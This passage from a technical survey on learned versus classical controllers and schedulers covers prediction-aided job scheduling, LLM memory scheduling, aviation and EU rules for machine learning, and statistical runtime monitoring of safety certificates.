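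A small change fixes this by making a job's rank rise again once the job has used up its predicted time, instead of going negative. In the example, the 100-minute job has a rank of 10 after 60 minutes, so a job with an estimate of one minute goes first. If every estimate lies between β and α times the true size, the mean time in the system is at most 3.5α/β times that of SRPT, and it converges to SRPT's as the estimates become exact. A simpler rule, which ranks jobs by their original estimate and ignores the time already served, has a smaller proven constant, 1.5 instead of 3.5, but its mean time does not converge to SRPT's as the estimates become exact.

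When estimates are between half and double the true value, α/β is 4, so the ceilings are 14 and 6 times the ideal. Without some limit on relative error, no constant ceiling is possible in some cases. The exponential errors in the table have no such limit, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Mitzenmacher and Shahout also point out that most of this work ignores the computation that predictions require. If the server makes the predictions, they add to its load. At a load of 0.95 and a mean service time of one second, spending 0.06 seconds on a prediction for each job raises the load to 1.007, so the queue grows without limit even if every prediction is perfect. One proposed scheduler therefore uses a lightweight model to predict whether each job is short or long, and runs a more computationally intensive model only on jobs marked long.

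### Misclassified jobs near full load

Mistaking a long job for a short one does more harm than the reverse, because it delays every job behind it, while a short job marked long mostly delays itself. Mitzenmacher and Shahout describe a case in which more than half of the one-bit predictions are wrong, yet using them still reduces delay because most of the errors concern short jobs. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for scheduling.

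Lee and colleagues analyse the related problem of misclassified jobs in heavy traffic, the limit in which load approaches one. When the true classes are known, a near-optimal rule serves the class with the largest product of service rate and current cost of further delay. Applying this rule to predicted classes is suboptimal because each predicted class mixes jobs from different true classes. Their corrected rule averages the delay costs over that mixture, using the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often jobs of each true class are assigned to each predicted class.

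Suppose every post takes equally long to review, and the harm from another minute's delay grows ten times as fast for a toxic post as for a harmless one. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the posts marked toxic are toxic, as are 10 per cent of those marked harmless. The average growth rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 for posts marked toxic and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for posts marked harmless. The uncorrected rule doesn't review a post marked harmless until it has waited ten times as long as the oldest post marked toxic, while the corrected rule reviews it after about 3.4 times as long.

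Lee and colleagues prove that in heavy traffic no feasible policy using the same classifier does better than the corrected rule, provided that delay costs rise steeply enough. This result gives the lowest cost attainable with a known error pattern, but it does not give an upper bound on the cost for arbitrary errors. If the confusion matrix changes after deployment, the rule's weights are wrong again. In a simulation with ten classes of real online comments, the corrected rule also beat the best of 672 configurations of a reinforcement-learning method.

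### Output lengths in language-model serving

A language model's answer takes up more memory as it grows, so a scheduler that underestimates the answer's length may run out of memory as well as serve requests in the wrong order. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) assumes that a model predicts an interval for each answer's length, from ℓ to u tokens. All requests are waiting at the start, and the goal is to minimise the sum of their completion times.

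The cautious scheduler, A_max, reserves memory for u tokens per answer, so it never runs out. Suppose there are five requests with one-token prompts, memory for 10 tokens, and a forecast of 1 to 4 tokens per answer, but every answer needs only one. Given the true lengths, a scheduler could run all five at once, for a total latency of 5. A_max reserves 5 tokens for each request, so it runs two at a time, for a total latency of 9. When memory is large, its competitive ratio is between r(1 + √r)/2 and r(1 + r)/2, where r = u/ℓ. The ratio is between 6 and 10 for r = 4, and at least 16,000 for r = 1,000.

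The other scheduler, A_min, starts by assuming that each answer has the minimum length ℓ. When memory is about to run out, it evicts requests, starting with those that have the smallest known minimum length. An evicted request must start again from scratch, but the scheduler records the number of tokens it had produced as its new minimum. The competitive ratio grows only like log r. Chen and colleagues work out in detail the case with large memory, negligible prompts and ℓ = 1, and prove that the ratio is then at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u, which is about 7.5 for answers of up to 1,000 tokens.

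Both schedulers were tested in simulation on 2,000 real chatbot conversations with a median answer of 43 tokens. When the forecast for every request was "1 to 1,000", A_min's average latency was almost the same as that of a scheduler that knew every length. Sorting requests into ten intervals of 100 tokens nearly halved A_max's latency, but A_min's was still lower. Every interval contained the true length by construction, so the tests measured the effect of vague forecasts, not wrong ones. If an answer exceeds the upper end of its interval, A_max can run out of memory, while A_min is unaffected because it ignores the upper end.

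Since A_min did so well with almost no information, a scheduler may not need a forecast. Feng, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference*, propose a rule that uses none. It runs every request for a short time slice, stops those that have not finished, and restarts them from the beginning with a longer slice. If slices double from one token, a request with a 100-token answer loses 127 tokens of work before it finishes in the 128-token slice. The rule also staggers the starting times so that requests do not reach their peak memory together. If memory holds 110 tokens and every answer is 10 tokens long, a scheduler that starts requests together can complete 11 every ten steps, while one that starts two at every step can complete 20.

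Feng and colleagues prove a competitive ratio of at most 61.92 for any memory size, and 32 when memory is large. A version given the true lengths has a ratio of at most 10.67, so perfect forecasts lower the proven bound about sixfold. In simulations that included conversations from the same dataset, their methods compared well with existing schedulers.

Chen and colleagues state that no scheduler without the true lengths can have a better ratio than A_min once memory is large. Feng and colleagues state that A_min cannot achieve a constant ratio, although their own rule does. These statements cannot both be true of the same model for arbitrarily wide intervals. The conflict matters little for practical lengths, because the sum that bounds A_min's ratio does not exceed 32 until answers reach tens of trillions of tokens. The newer rule's main advantage is that its guarantee also covers small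 memories. Neither result covers requests that keep arriving, so neither gives the capacity threshold beyond which a server's backlog grows.

### Cost ratios and hard limits

A competitive ratio limits only the total cost, so a controller can achieve a low ratio and still fail seriously. In the earlier scalar loop with a constant disturbance of 1, the lowest possible cost over 10,000 steps is about 9,330. Suppose a controller acts optimally except at one step, when a very inaccurate forecast makes it push the state 10 units too far. This adds 240 to the cost, so the ratio is only 1.03. But if the state must stay below 5 for safety, the error violates that limit. Linear-quadratic control doesn't include such limits, and it also assumes that the actuator can deliver any correction the formula requires.

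Schedulers have the same problem with deadlines. If 100 requests could each finish in one second, a ratio of 2 allows 99 of them to take one second and the last to take 100. The proven upper bounds are also high for an operator with a response-time target. A ratio of 61.92 would allow an average response time of about a minute where one second was possible.

Sometimes the method sacrifices individual requests to protect the total. *Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management* (Hsieh and Liang, 2026) studies a gate for a network switch. Packets of different values arrive at a buffer of limited size, and the gate may discard packets it has already accepted. A gate that blindly follows a forecast of the arrivals is optimal if the forecast is right, but its loss is unbounded if the forecast is wrong. Hsieh and Liang therefore simulate a rule with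 a proven guarantee alongside the gate, and switch to that rule permanently if the gate has delivered less value than the simulation, or too little compared with the forecast plan. With this safeguard, the optimum is at most about 1.73 times the value delivered over a long run, which matches the best guarantee known without forecasts.

When the switch happens, the gate discards the packets in the buffer. The loss is at most one full buffer, which becomes a negligible share of the total as the total grows. With a buffer of 1,000 packets and a run of a million equally valuable ones, the loss is at most 0.1 per cent. But an operator who had promised to deliver every accepted packet would break that promise for up to 1,000 packets at once.

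A designer who needs a hard limit has to prove it separately. In the simple λ-confident loop, suppose the disturbance never exceeds 1 in size and the controller clips the forecast to the same range. The leftover disturbance is then at most 1 + λ in size, so a state that starts within 2(1 + λ) of zero stays there. To keep the state within 3 of zero, the designer must keep λ at or below 0.5. The self-tuning version would need the same cap, even if months of accurate forecasts had moved its estimate of λ close to 1.

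## The case for keeping learned models out of the loop

If a designer has to prove every hard limit separately anyway, the learned model may not need to be in the loop. Sceptics of learned control would let a model advise operators or help engineers choose settings offline, while a conventional controller with a fixed rule acts on the plant. In the scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), for example, a learned tool could propose a gain k for u = −kx. An engineer would install that gain only if it lay between 0.2 and 2.2, the range in which the loop is stable. The stability proof is classical and does not depend on the model's training data.

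### What online learning added in one web service

Barot and Borkhatariya tested whether a program that learns on a live system beats settings chosen beforehand. Their program adjusts Resilience4j, a library that helps Java services cope when a service they depend on slows down or fails. It sets the circuit breaker, the rule for retrying failed calls, and the "bulkhead", which limits how many calls run at once. These settings interact, and a strict breaker can turn a short burst of errors into a full outage. Development teams usually set them once and leave them alone.

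The learner is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one option from a menu, using current measurements, and learns from the score that follows. Every minute it chose one of 30 complete configurations. The score started at 1 and lost

- the 99th-percentile response time divided by 500 milliseconds,
- the error rate divided by 5 per cent, and
- half a point for each extra attempt per request.

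A minute in which that response time exceeded 500 milliseconds scored −2.

In the first design, the bandit could choose any of the 30 configurations. Sixteen of them had breakers so strict that more than half of all requests failed under at least one type of fault, and the bandit kept selecting them. It did worse than the default settings, on the score it was optimising, in three of the four faults where the response-time target was attainable.

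The second design removed those 16 configurations with a simple rule that no breaker may open below a 45 per cent failure rate or count a call as slow if it finishes within 500 milliseconds. The program also stops using a poorly performing configuration for 30 minutes, and it sets a minimum score of −2 for each minute so that one very bad minute no longer dominates the average.

Each run in the table lasted 80 minutes with 50 simulated users. Each cell gives the average score and the share of users' requests that failed or took over a second. Barot and Borkhatariya found the best fixed configuration by trying each one for two minutes, then ran it for the full 80.

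| Fault in the other service | Learner, reduced menu | Learner, full menu | Default settings | Best fixed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms delay, 4% errors | +0.26; 0.1% | +0.44; 0.3% | −2.00; 0.1% | +0.52; 0.0% |
| 200 ms delay, 10% errors | −1.82; 5.8% | −1.86; 9.4% | −2.00; 1.0% | −1.44; 9.4% |
| 30% errors | −0.32; 9.4% | −0.85; 31.4% | −2.00; 32.5% | +0.25; 2.6% |
| Delay alternating between 0 and 500 ms | −0.45; 2.3% | −0.76; 8.5% | −0.84; 0.0% | −0.76; 0.0% |

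The learner with the reduced menu scored higher than the default under all four faults. The learner with the full menu did too when the floor of −2 was applied, so the finding that this learner was worse than doing nothing depends on how much a very bad minute lowers the score.

The last column matters more to a sceptic because it shows what offline tuning can achieve. The best fixed configuration scored significantly higher than the learner in the second and third rows. In the first row, the learner lost points while trying other configurations, then settled on the best fixed one and matched its score exactly after 40 minutes. The learner won only in the last row, where the delay changed every five minutes and no single configuration suited both phases.

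Even that win depends on how the score weighs failed requests against response time. The learner failed 2.3 per cent of requests in the last row, while the default and the best fixed configuration failed almost none. A minute with a 99th-percentile response time of 510 milliseconds and no failures scores −2. A minute at 100 milliseconds in which a tenth of requests fail scores 1 − 0.2 − 2 = −1.2, so the learner is rewarded for choosing the faster minute despite its failures. Barot and Borkhatariya accept that this trade-off should be decided separately for each service. An operator who has promised to answer every request would choose the fixed configuration.

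Learning from the measurements also seems to have added little. A simpler bandit that ignored them and used the same reduced menu of configurations scored lower on average in three of the four cases, but no difference was statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from removing the dangerous configurations, which an engineer can do without a learner. But Barot and Borkhatariya derived their rule for removing configurations from the same trials they used to evaluate it, so other services may need a different rule.

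The experiment's first version also supports the sceptics, because it didn't count rejections and so made the learner's 99th-percentile response times look 9 to 12 times lower than the default's. With fixed settings, the same mistake would only have produced a misleading report, but the learner acted on the false numbers. Barot and Borkhatariya now measure at the outermost layer, the one users see, and they read back the live settings after each change. They treat a result that looks too good as a bug until they can explain it.

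The best fixed configuration has an unfair advantage, however, because the researchers chose it knowing which fault would occur. An operator has to choose before the fault, and a poor choice can do badly. With the default settings, waits between retries pushed the 99th-percentile response time to between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, which missed the target in every minute under three of the four faults. The study does not report how well the best single configuration for all four faults would have done.

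All the runs used the same workload, and each baseline ran only once. They are reasonable evidence that a learner gains little over good fixed settings when conditions are steady. They are weaker evidence about systems whose conditions change faster than engineers can retune the settings. In simulated traffic, however, a learned mix of two signal controllers cut delay by about 7 per cent compared with the best fixed mix.

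### A low average cost and a small margin

A learned policy can have the lowest average cost in tests and still be the first to fail when conditions change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to measure this. Let R be the random cost of one run, P its distribution under test conditions, and y the highest average cost the operator can tolerate. They define

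I(y) = the smallest D(Q‖P) over all distributions Q with average cost at least y.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Namkoong and colleagues call I(y) "stability", but it differs from the stability of a control loop, so "shift tolerance" is a clearer name. A large I(y) means the environment has to change a lot before the average cost becomes unacceptable.

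Suppose a learned scheduler has an average daily cost of 9 and a classical rule has an average of 10, and the operator can tolerate 20. The learned scheduler's costs follow an exponential distribution, so most days are cheap and a few are very expensive. The classical rule's costs follow a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which varies about half as much. For an exponential distribution with mean m, and a chi-squared distribution with mean k, the formulas are

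I(y) = y/m − 1 − ln(y/m) and I(y) = ½[y − k − k ln(y/k)].

The values are 0.42 for the learned scheduler and 1.53 for the classical rule. The learned scheduler looks 10 per cent better in a test, but a much smaller change in conditions raises its average cost above 20.

If conditions have not changed, the same quantity, I(y), also limits the chance that the average over n independent days exceeds y. That chance is at most e to the power −nI(y). For ten days, this bound is about 1.4 per cent for the learned scheduler and one in 4.6 million for the classical rule.

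Shift tolerance is hard to estimate for severe failures because the estimate depends on rare, high-cost runs. For costs that behave like the exponential distribution, if y is at most twice the average, the best possible estimator's error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as much data. If y is ten times the average, the error shrinks only with the tenth root, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on these rates. An operator with a few months of records may therefore know a policy's average cost well but have little idea how much change the policy can withstand.

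The measure also covers only changes in how often already possible costs occur. If a retry storm produces costs that cannot occur under test conditions, the divergence is infinite, and the number does not reflect this.

Namkoong and colleagues trained two standard models on data from 2015 to predict whether a person was using healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on other records from 2015, but their performance diverged sharply in later years. An ordinary accuracy test therefore could not be used to identify the more durable model. Because both models were learned, the example does not show that a classical rule would have lasted better.

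Direct comparisons in queues give sceptics some support. *QGym* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests learned and classical schedulers on a common set of simulated networks. The classical ones include MaxWeight and the cμ-rule, which ranks each class of job by the cost of keeping one job waiting multiplied by the rate at which the server completes such jobs. The learned ones use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Unmodified PPO failed to keep the queues stable. With a simple modification inspired by queueing theory, it beat the classical rules in 77 per cent of cases, and its relative gains were larger when arrival and service times were more variable. But it struggled on larger, more realistic networks.

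The benchmark compares costs under given arrival patterns and does not measure how much those patterns can change before a scheduler fails. Two results from earlier sections come closer to testing this, and they are mixed. The learned signal mix kept its advantage when Zhu and Tan moved it to another city, although it could choose only among combinations of two proven controllers. Li and colleagues' vehicle-charging policy did clearly worse alone than with a fallback on days when the pandemic had changed charging habits.

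Defenders of learned control reply that classical controllers also depend on models that nobody has fully checked. The cμ-rule depends on correct service rates, and its optimality proof covers only a single server. Jäger and colleagues used conventional fallback controllers in their robot tests, but the guarantee still failed on the real robot because the equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. A one-line priority rule destabilised the Rybko–Stolyar network at a load of 0.7.

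A classical controller can be wrong, but its stability margin is usually easier to find than a neural network's. With u = −0.7x, the scalar loop settles whenever the plant's true growth factor lies between −0.3 and 1.7, which an engineer can work out from the formula. Finding the corresponding range for a neural network requires a verifier, and may be infeasible if the network is large.

### What aviation authorities accept

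Civil aviation's software rules are some of the most demanding, and they do not yet cover learned controllers in the most critical functions. Conventional standards require engineers to specify what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and run tests that exercise every part of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this fails for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a workable approval process.

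SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

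SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that would cover only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model may not change in service. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing above level C, so developers cannot use the standard for a function that the safety assessment places at level A or B.

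These limits exclude most of the learned controllers described so far, because their developers trained them by reinforcement learning. A network that imitates a human driver, like the one on Jäger and colleagues' robot, would at least meet the limit on training method. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE's analysis of what that would require is due in June 2027.

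Industry documents disagree about whether learned software is unpredictable. EUROCAE's working group attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and the draft standard treats a deployed model as ordinary software that either meets its requirements or does not. For a network with fixed weights, the second view is more accurate because the same input normally produces the same output. The difficulty is that engineers lack a way to establish what the network does for inputs they have not tried.

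The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the work needed to fill this gap "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance requires developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Developers must also measure performance on independent data, show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it, and give a numerical bound on how well it generalises to new inputs. EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, and it will not lower the level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

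A bound on generalisation is weaker than the certificates that control theorists want. If a developer runs 100,000 independent test cases and finds no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 decisions fail. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the result still allows about one failure an hour. The states in a closed loop are also not independent, because each decision affects the next state.

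EASA is still developing its AI rules. It proposed the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that the current proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each new model through a documented change, so a program that learned in service, like the Resilience4j bandit, would not qualify.

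In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a consultation draft of its next guidance document, which extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present. This points towards eventual approval of some learned controllers, but the draft does not certify anything.

The US Federal Aviation Administration works from individual applications instead. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes complies with existing rules. The function is at level D and only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. Sceptics favour this arrangement, so the agreement does not show that regulators would accept a network that flies the aircraft.

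### European rules for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act applies beyond aviation and is less restrictive. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. The system must allow effective human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.

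The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for safety components in critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

The Act does not ban learned controllers from control loops or require a stability proof. It lets providers achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so a learned controller with a Simplex-style fallback is one possible way to meet the robustness requirement. The provider still has to meet the Act's other requirements.

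Defenders of guarded control can cite less support from aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that authorities are still exploring. EASA refuses to lower a component's level just because it sits inside a larger system, but this leaves open whether an independent, fully certified guard would justify a lower level. Until an authority decides, a manufacturer who relies on a guard risks having to certify the learned controller at the full level anyway.

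### When a model only advises

Keeping the model out of the loop does not remove its influence if people follow its advice. An operator who accepts every recommendation is only carrying out the model's output, so the model is back in the closed loop. For example, when NESO's solar forecast is too high, the grid has too little reserve, whether a program or a person ordered the reserve.

In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA asks for training, alerts, a workable way to override the system, and a role a person can realistically perform in abnormal conditions. A human controller who has accepted 500 good forecasts in a row may have neither the time nor the information to recognise the first bad one.

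Human approval also adds delay, which can destabilise a loop that was stable without it. In the earlier server example, orders took effect after three minutes, and the shortage settled if the program ordered less than about 62 per cent of it each minute. Suppose an operator now takes three minutes to approve each order. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−5),

and it settles only if k is below about 0.28. A program that orders half the shortage each minute would have been stable on its own, but with a careful operator approving every order, the swings grow.

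Offline tuning avoids this delay because nobody has to approve anything while the plant is running, but the result still needs to be checked. For AI tools that approved aviation organisations use, EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

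Checking a proposed gain for the scalar loop takes one line of arithmetic, so it hardly matters how the learned tool arrived at it. Checking a table of 10,000 signal timings or a forecast of tomorrow's demand is much harder. The operator can't compare the forecast with actual demand until the day is over, so the operator has to limit how far the forecast can move the reserve.

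## Whether the assumptions behind a guarantee hold in operation

An operator who limits how far a forecast can move the reserve assumes that the forecast will never miss demand by more than the remaining reserve can cover. Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions like this one, but the five approaches need different ones. The last row of the table shows what usually happens when an assumption is wrong.

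| Approach | Plant | Sensors | Disturbances | Arrivals | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the learned part | Equations are right, or wrong by a known amount | State is right, or its error is in the proof | Within the bound in the proof | Within the range checked | None needed |
| Guard it | Model shows when recovery is still possible | Guard's readings are right and on time | Within the switching margin | Inside the capacity region or the reservation | Safe or stable from wherever it takes over |
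| Choose among stable controllers | Has the structure the proof uses, such as lossless power lines | Queue lengths or frequency are right | Bounded | Inside the capacity region | None needed |
| Bound harm by error | Known, and linear or nearly so | Past forecast errors are measurable | Bounded, if there is a hard limit | Load below one | Stable, because its cost sets the worst case |
| Keep it out | Within the fixed controller's margin | As in any control loop | Within the same margin | Inside the capacity region | The fixed controller is the only one |
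| *If the assumption is wrong* | *The proof describes a different plant* | *The controller or guard acts wrongly or late* | *The state ends further from its target or leaves the safe set* | *The backlog grows or requests lose their places* | *Nothing else protects the plant* |

A proof can easily assume a bound on disturbances, but that bound is hard to justify from data. Suppose an engineer records a robot's model errors 20 times a second for an hour and uses the largest of the 72,000 errors as the bound d. Even if the next hour is statistically identical, on average about one error in that hour will exceed d. The bound therefore needs a margin, or a physical reason why larger errors can't occur.

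### Testing stability from recorded data

A certificate normally requires equations for the plant. Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, test a trained network using a short record of the plant's states and controls instead. Their test either proves that the loop settles when it starts in a certain region or is inconclusive.

The test applies to linear plants, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where the matrices A and B are unknown. In a linear plant, any weighted sum of recorded steps is another step that the plant could make. Suppose someone records two steps of the scalar plant. From x = 1 with u = 0, the next state is 1.2. From x = 1.2 with u = −1, it is 0.44. To find the effect of u = −0.7 at x = 1, add 0.16 times the first step to 0.7 times the second. The states add up to 1, the controls to −0.7, and the next states to 0.5, the correct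 next state.

For a general plant, let the columns of X₋ be the recorded states and the columns of X₊ the states one step later. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. A solver looks for P and a non-negative number λ for each neuron such that

X₊ᵀPX₊ − X₋ᵀPX₋ + N(λ) ≺ 0,

with the first two terms padded with zeros to the size of N. The symbol ≺ 0 means that multiplying the matrix by any nonzero vector on both sides gives a negative number. The first two terms give the change in V for any weighted sum of recorded steps. N(λ) describes the network through bounds on its neurons, such as the fact that tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v when v is between 0 and 1. This term is never negative for outputs the network can produce, so V must fall. A second inequality keeps the certified region within the range where the neuron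 bounds hold.

The record needs at least as many steps as states and controls combined, and the steps must differ enough. A loop that already runs with u = −0.7x goes through the states 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Because each control is −0.7 times the state, no weighted sum of these steps shows what a different control would do, so the record fails the test's data condition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data from a running loop may not meet the condition and leave this for future work. An engineer may therefore have to disturb the plant on purpose, which the operator of a power grid might not allow.

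Random pushes on the plant also distort the record. If the columns of E are the unknown pushes during the recording, the engineer must supply matrices Q and R for which

EQEᵀ ≺ R.

In the simplest case, the assumption limits the sum of the squared disturbances. The test then requires the Lyapunov function V to decrease for every plant that could have produced the recorded data within that limit. In the scalar example, if the sum is less than 0.01, the state shrinks at each step to between 0.43 and 0.57 of its previous value, so the loop is stable whichever of these plants produced the data.

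In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, three steps of 0.02 seconds were enough to certify a controller with 64 neurons. The full range of states had an area of 60, of which the certified region covered 1.76 with clean data and 1.42 with noisy data. The noise was very small, since its bound allowed no push to change the angle by more than about 0.04 degrees.

The simulated pendulum was also exactly linear, so the experiment did not test the method's most doubtful assumption. A linear plant follows the same rule in every state, which is why 0.06 seconds of data can be enough. A real vehicle's wheels may slip only at high speed, and a short record made at low speed would not include any slipping.

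### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A plant can change after a verifier has checked its certificate, for example when a joint wears out. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a learned barrier function, B, while the plant runs. B is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. Inside the safe set, its expected next value must not exceed its current value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B, so a plant that starts at B = 0.05 stays safe with at least 95 per cent probability.

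The monitor tests only the condition on the expected next value, because the others do not depend on how the plant moves. B can rise by chance at any step, so a single rise does not show that the condition has failed. Repeating an ordinary statistical test would produce too many false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run on 14 independent sets of data, gives at least one false alarm more than half the time, and this monitor makes hundreds of checks per run.

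Cao and colleagues solve this with a betting scheme. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, where λ is the size of the bet and δ is the change in B. When B is 0.2 and λ is 2, a rise to 0.25 multiplies the stake by 1.1, and a fall to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.9. If the barrier condition holds, the monitor can't make a profit on average, however it chooses λ in advance. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. This limit holds however often the monitor checks.

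The program bets more when B has risen steadily and bets nothing when B has recently fallen. It never bets more than 1/B, so its stake can't go negative. In simulations with valid barriers, the false-alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9 per cent, below the permitted 5 per cent.

Detection can be slow because the evidence has to build up. In one simulated oscillator with an invalid barrier, the stake took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and a monitor that ran for only 100 steps raised no alarms. The limit on λ also rules out some detections. If B rises at every step from 0.1 to 1, the stake can grow at most tenfold, so the plant can reach the edge of the safe set before the stake reaches the alarm threshold of 20. The stake can grow more when B fluctuates, because the monitor can stop betting while B falls.

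The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They injected faults that rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand, and each alarm locked the arm's brakes. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 with it. In one run, the alarm came after 7.7 seconds, 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left. In most of the missed cases, the fault drove the arm out within about two seconds.

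These figures come from a version with a lower threshold early in each run, which detects faults sooner but raises the limit on false alarms from 10 per cent to 27. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. No alarms occurred in 30 runs without faults, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent. The limit applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day could have several false alarms daily. Dividing the permitted rate among the runs would prevent this, but it would raise the threshold and delay detection.

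The monitor used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. An alarm is evidence against the certificate but does not predict danger. In another test, an alarm went off in 47 per cent of runs although the plant never left its safe set.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

After an alarm, training a new certificate from scratch can take too long. The existing certificate can be repaired more quickly if the plant behaves as before and the only change is a new obstacle, such as a rockfall on a mining robot's daily route. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* by changing the certificate only near the obstacle.

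The program draws a box around the obstacle with some margin. If the obstacle is between 2 and 3 metres along a track and the margin is 1 metre, the box runs from 1 to 4 metres. The old controller and barrier function still apply outside the box. Inside, the program first keeps the controller and searches for new weights for the last layer of the barrier network. The safety conditions are linear in those weights, so a standard linear-programming solver can find them. If no weights work, the program adjusts the controller as well. If that also fails, it retrains both networks, but only inside the box.

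The solver checks the conditions on a grid, with a margin to cover the states in between. For example, if a condition's value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, a value of −0.1 or less at every grid point ensures that the condition's value is not positive anywhere. The program must also check every place where a trajectory can enter or leave the box. The old and new barrier functions could each be valid on their own side and still allow an unsafe trajectory if their values are incompatible at the crossing.

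Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small simulated plants and repaired the certificate every time. The first repair took 50 seconds to 15.5 minutes, depending on the plant, and the second and third took 11 to 86 seconds. Full retraining for the first obstacle took 19 to 25 minutes on three of the plants and did not finish within two hours on the fourth. For later obstacles, it did not finish within two hours on any plant. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16 per cent less reward than the originals. When they shrank the box to 60 per cent of its default size, repair failed on both plants for which they report results.

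For obstacles that stay in place, repair can also require less computation than a shield. In 200 runs of one plant with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds of computing time, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. But the plant needs a safe way to wait during a repair, so a moving vehicle still needs a fallback that can stop it. The method also needs a perception system to locate the obstacle, and it relies on the original plant equations, so it can't repair a certificate that fails because the wheels slip.

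### Intervals for load forecasts

Demand has no equations of motion to verify, so operators often judge forecasts by their past errors. Conformal prediction uses those errors to put an interval around each new forecast. For 90 per cent coverage, the basic method sorts the sizes of n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The interval extends that far on either side of the forecast.

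*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) applies conformal prediction to hourly electricity demand in New England. With a year of data (8,760 hours) to set the interval, the basic rule uses the 7,885th smallest error as the cutoff. The paper's cutoff is 548.66 megawatts, so a forecast of 15,000 megawatts gives an interval from 14,451 to 15,549 megawatts.

This method gives at least 90 per cent coverage however poor the forecaster is, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) notes that electricity prices fit this assumption poorly because they depend on earlier prices and their behaviour changes over time. Errors in demand forecasts can also cluster, for example when a forecaster underestimates air-conditioning use throughout a heatwave.

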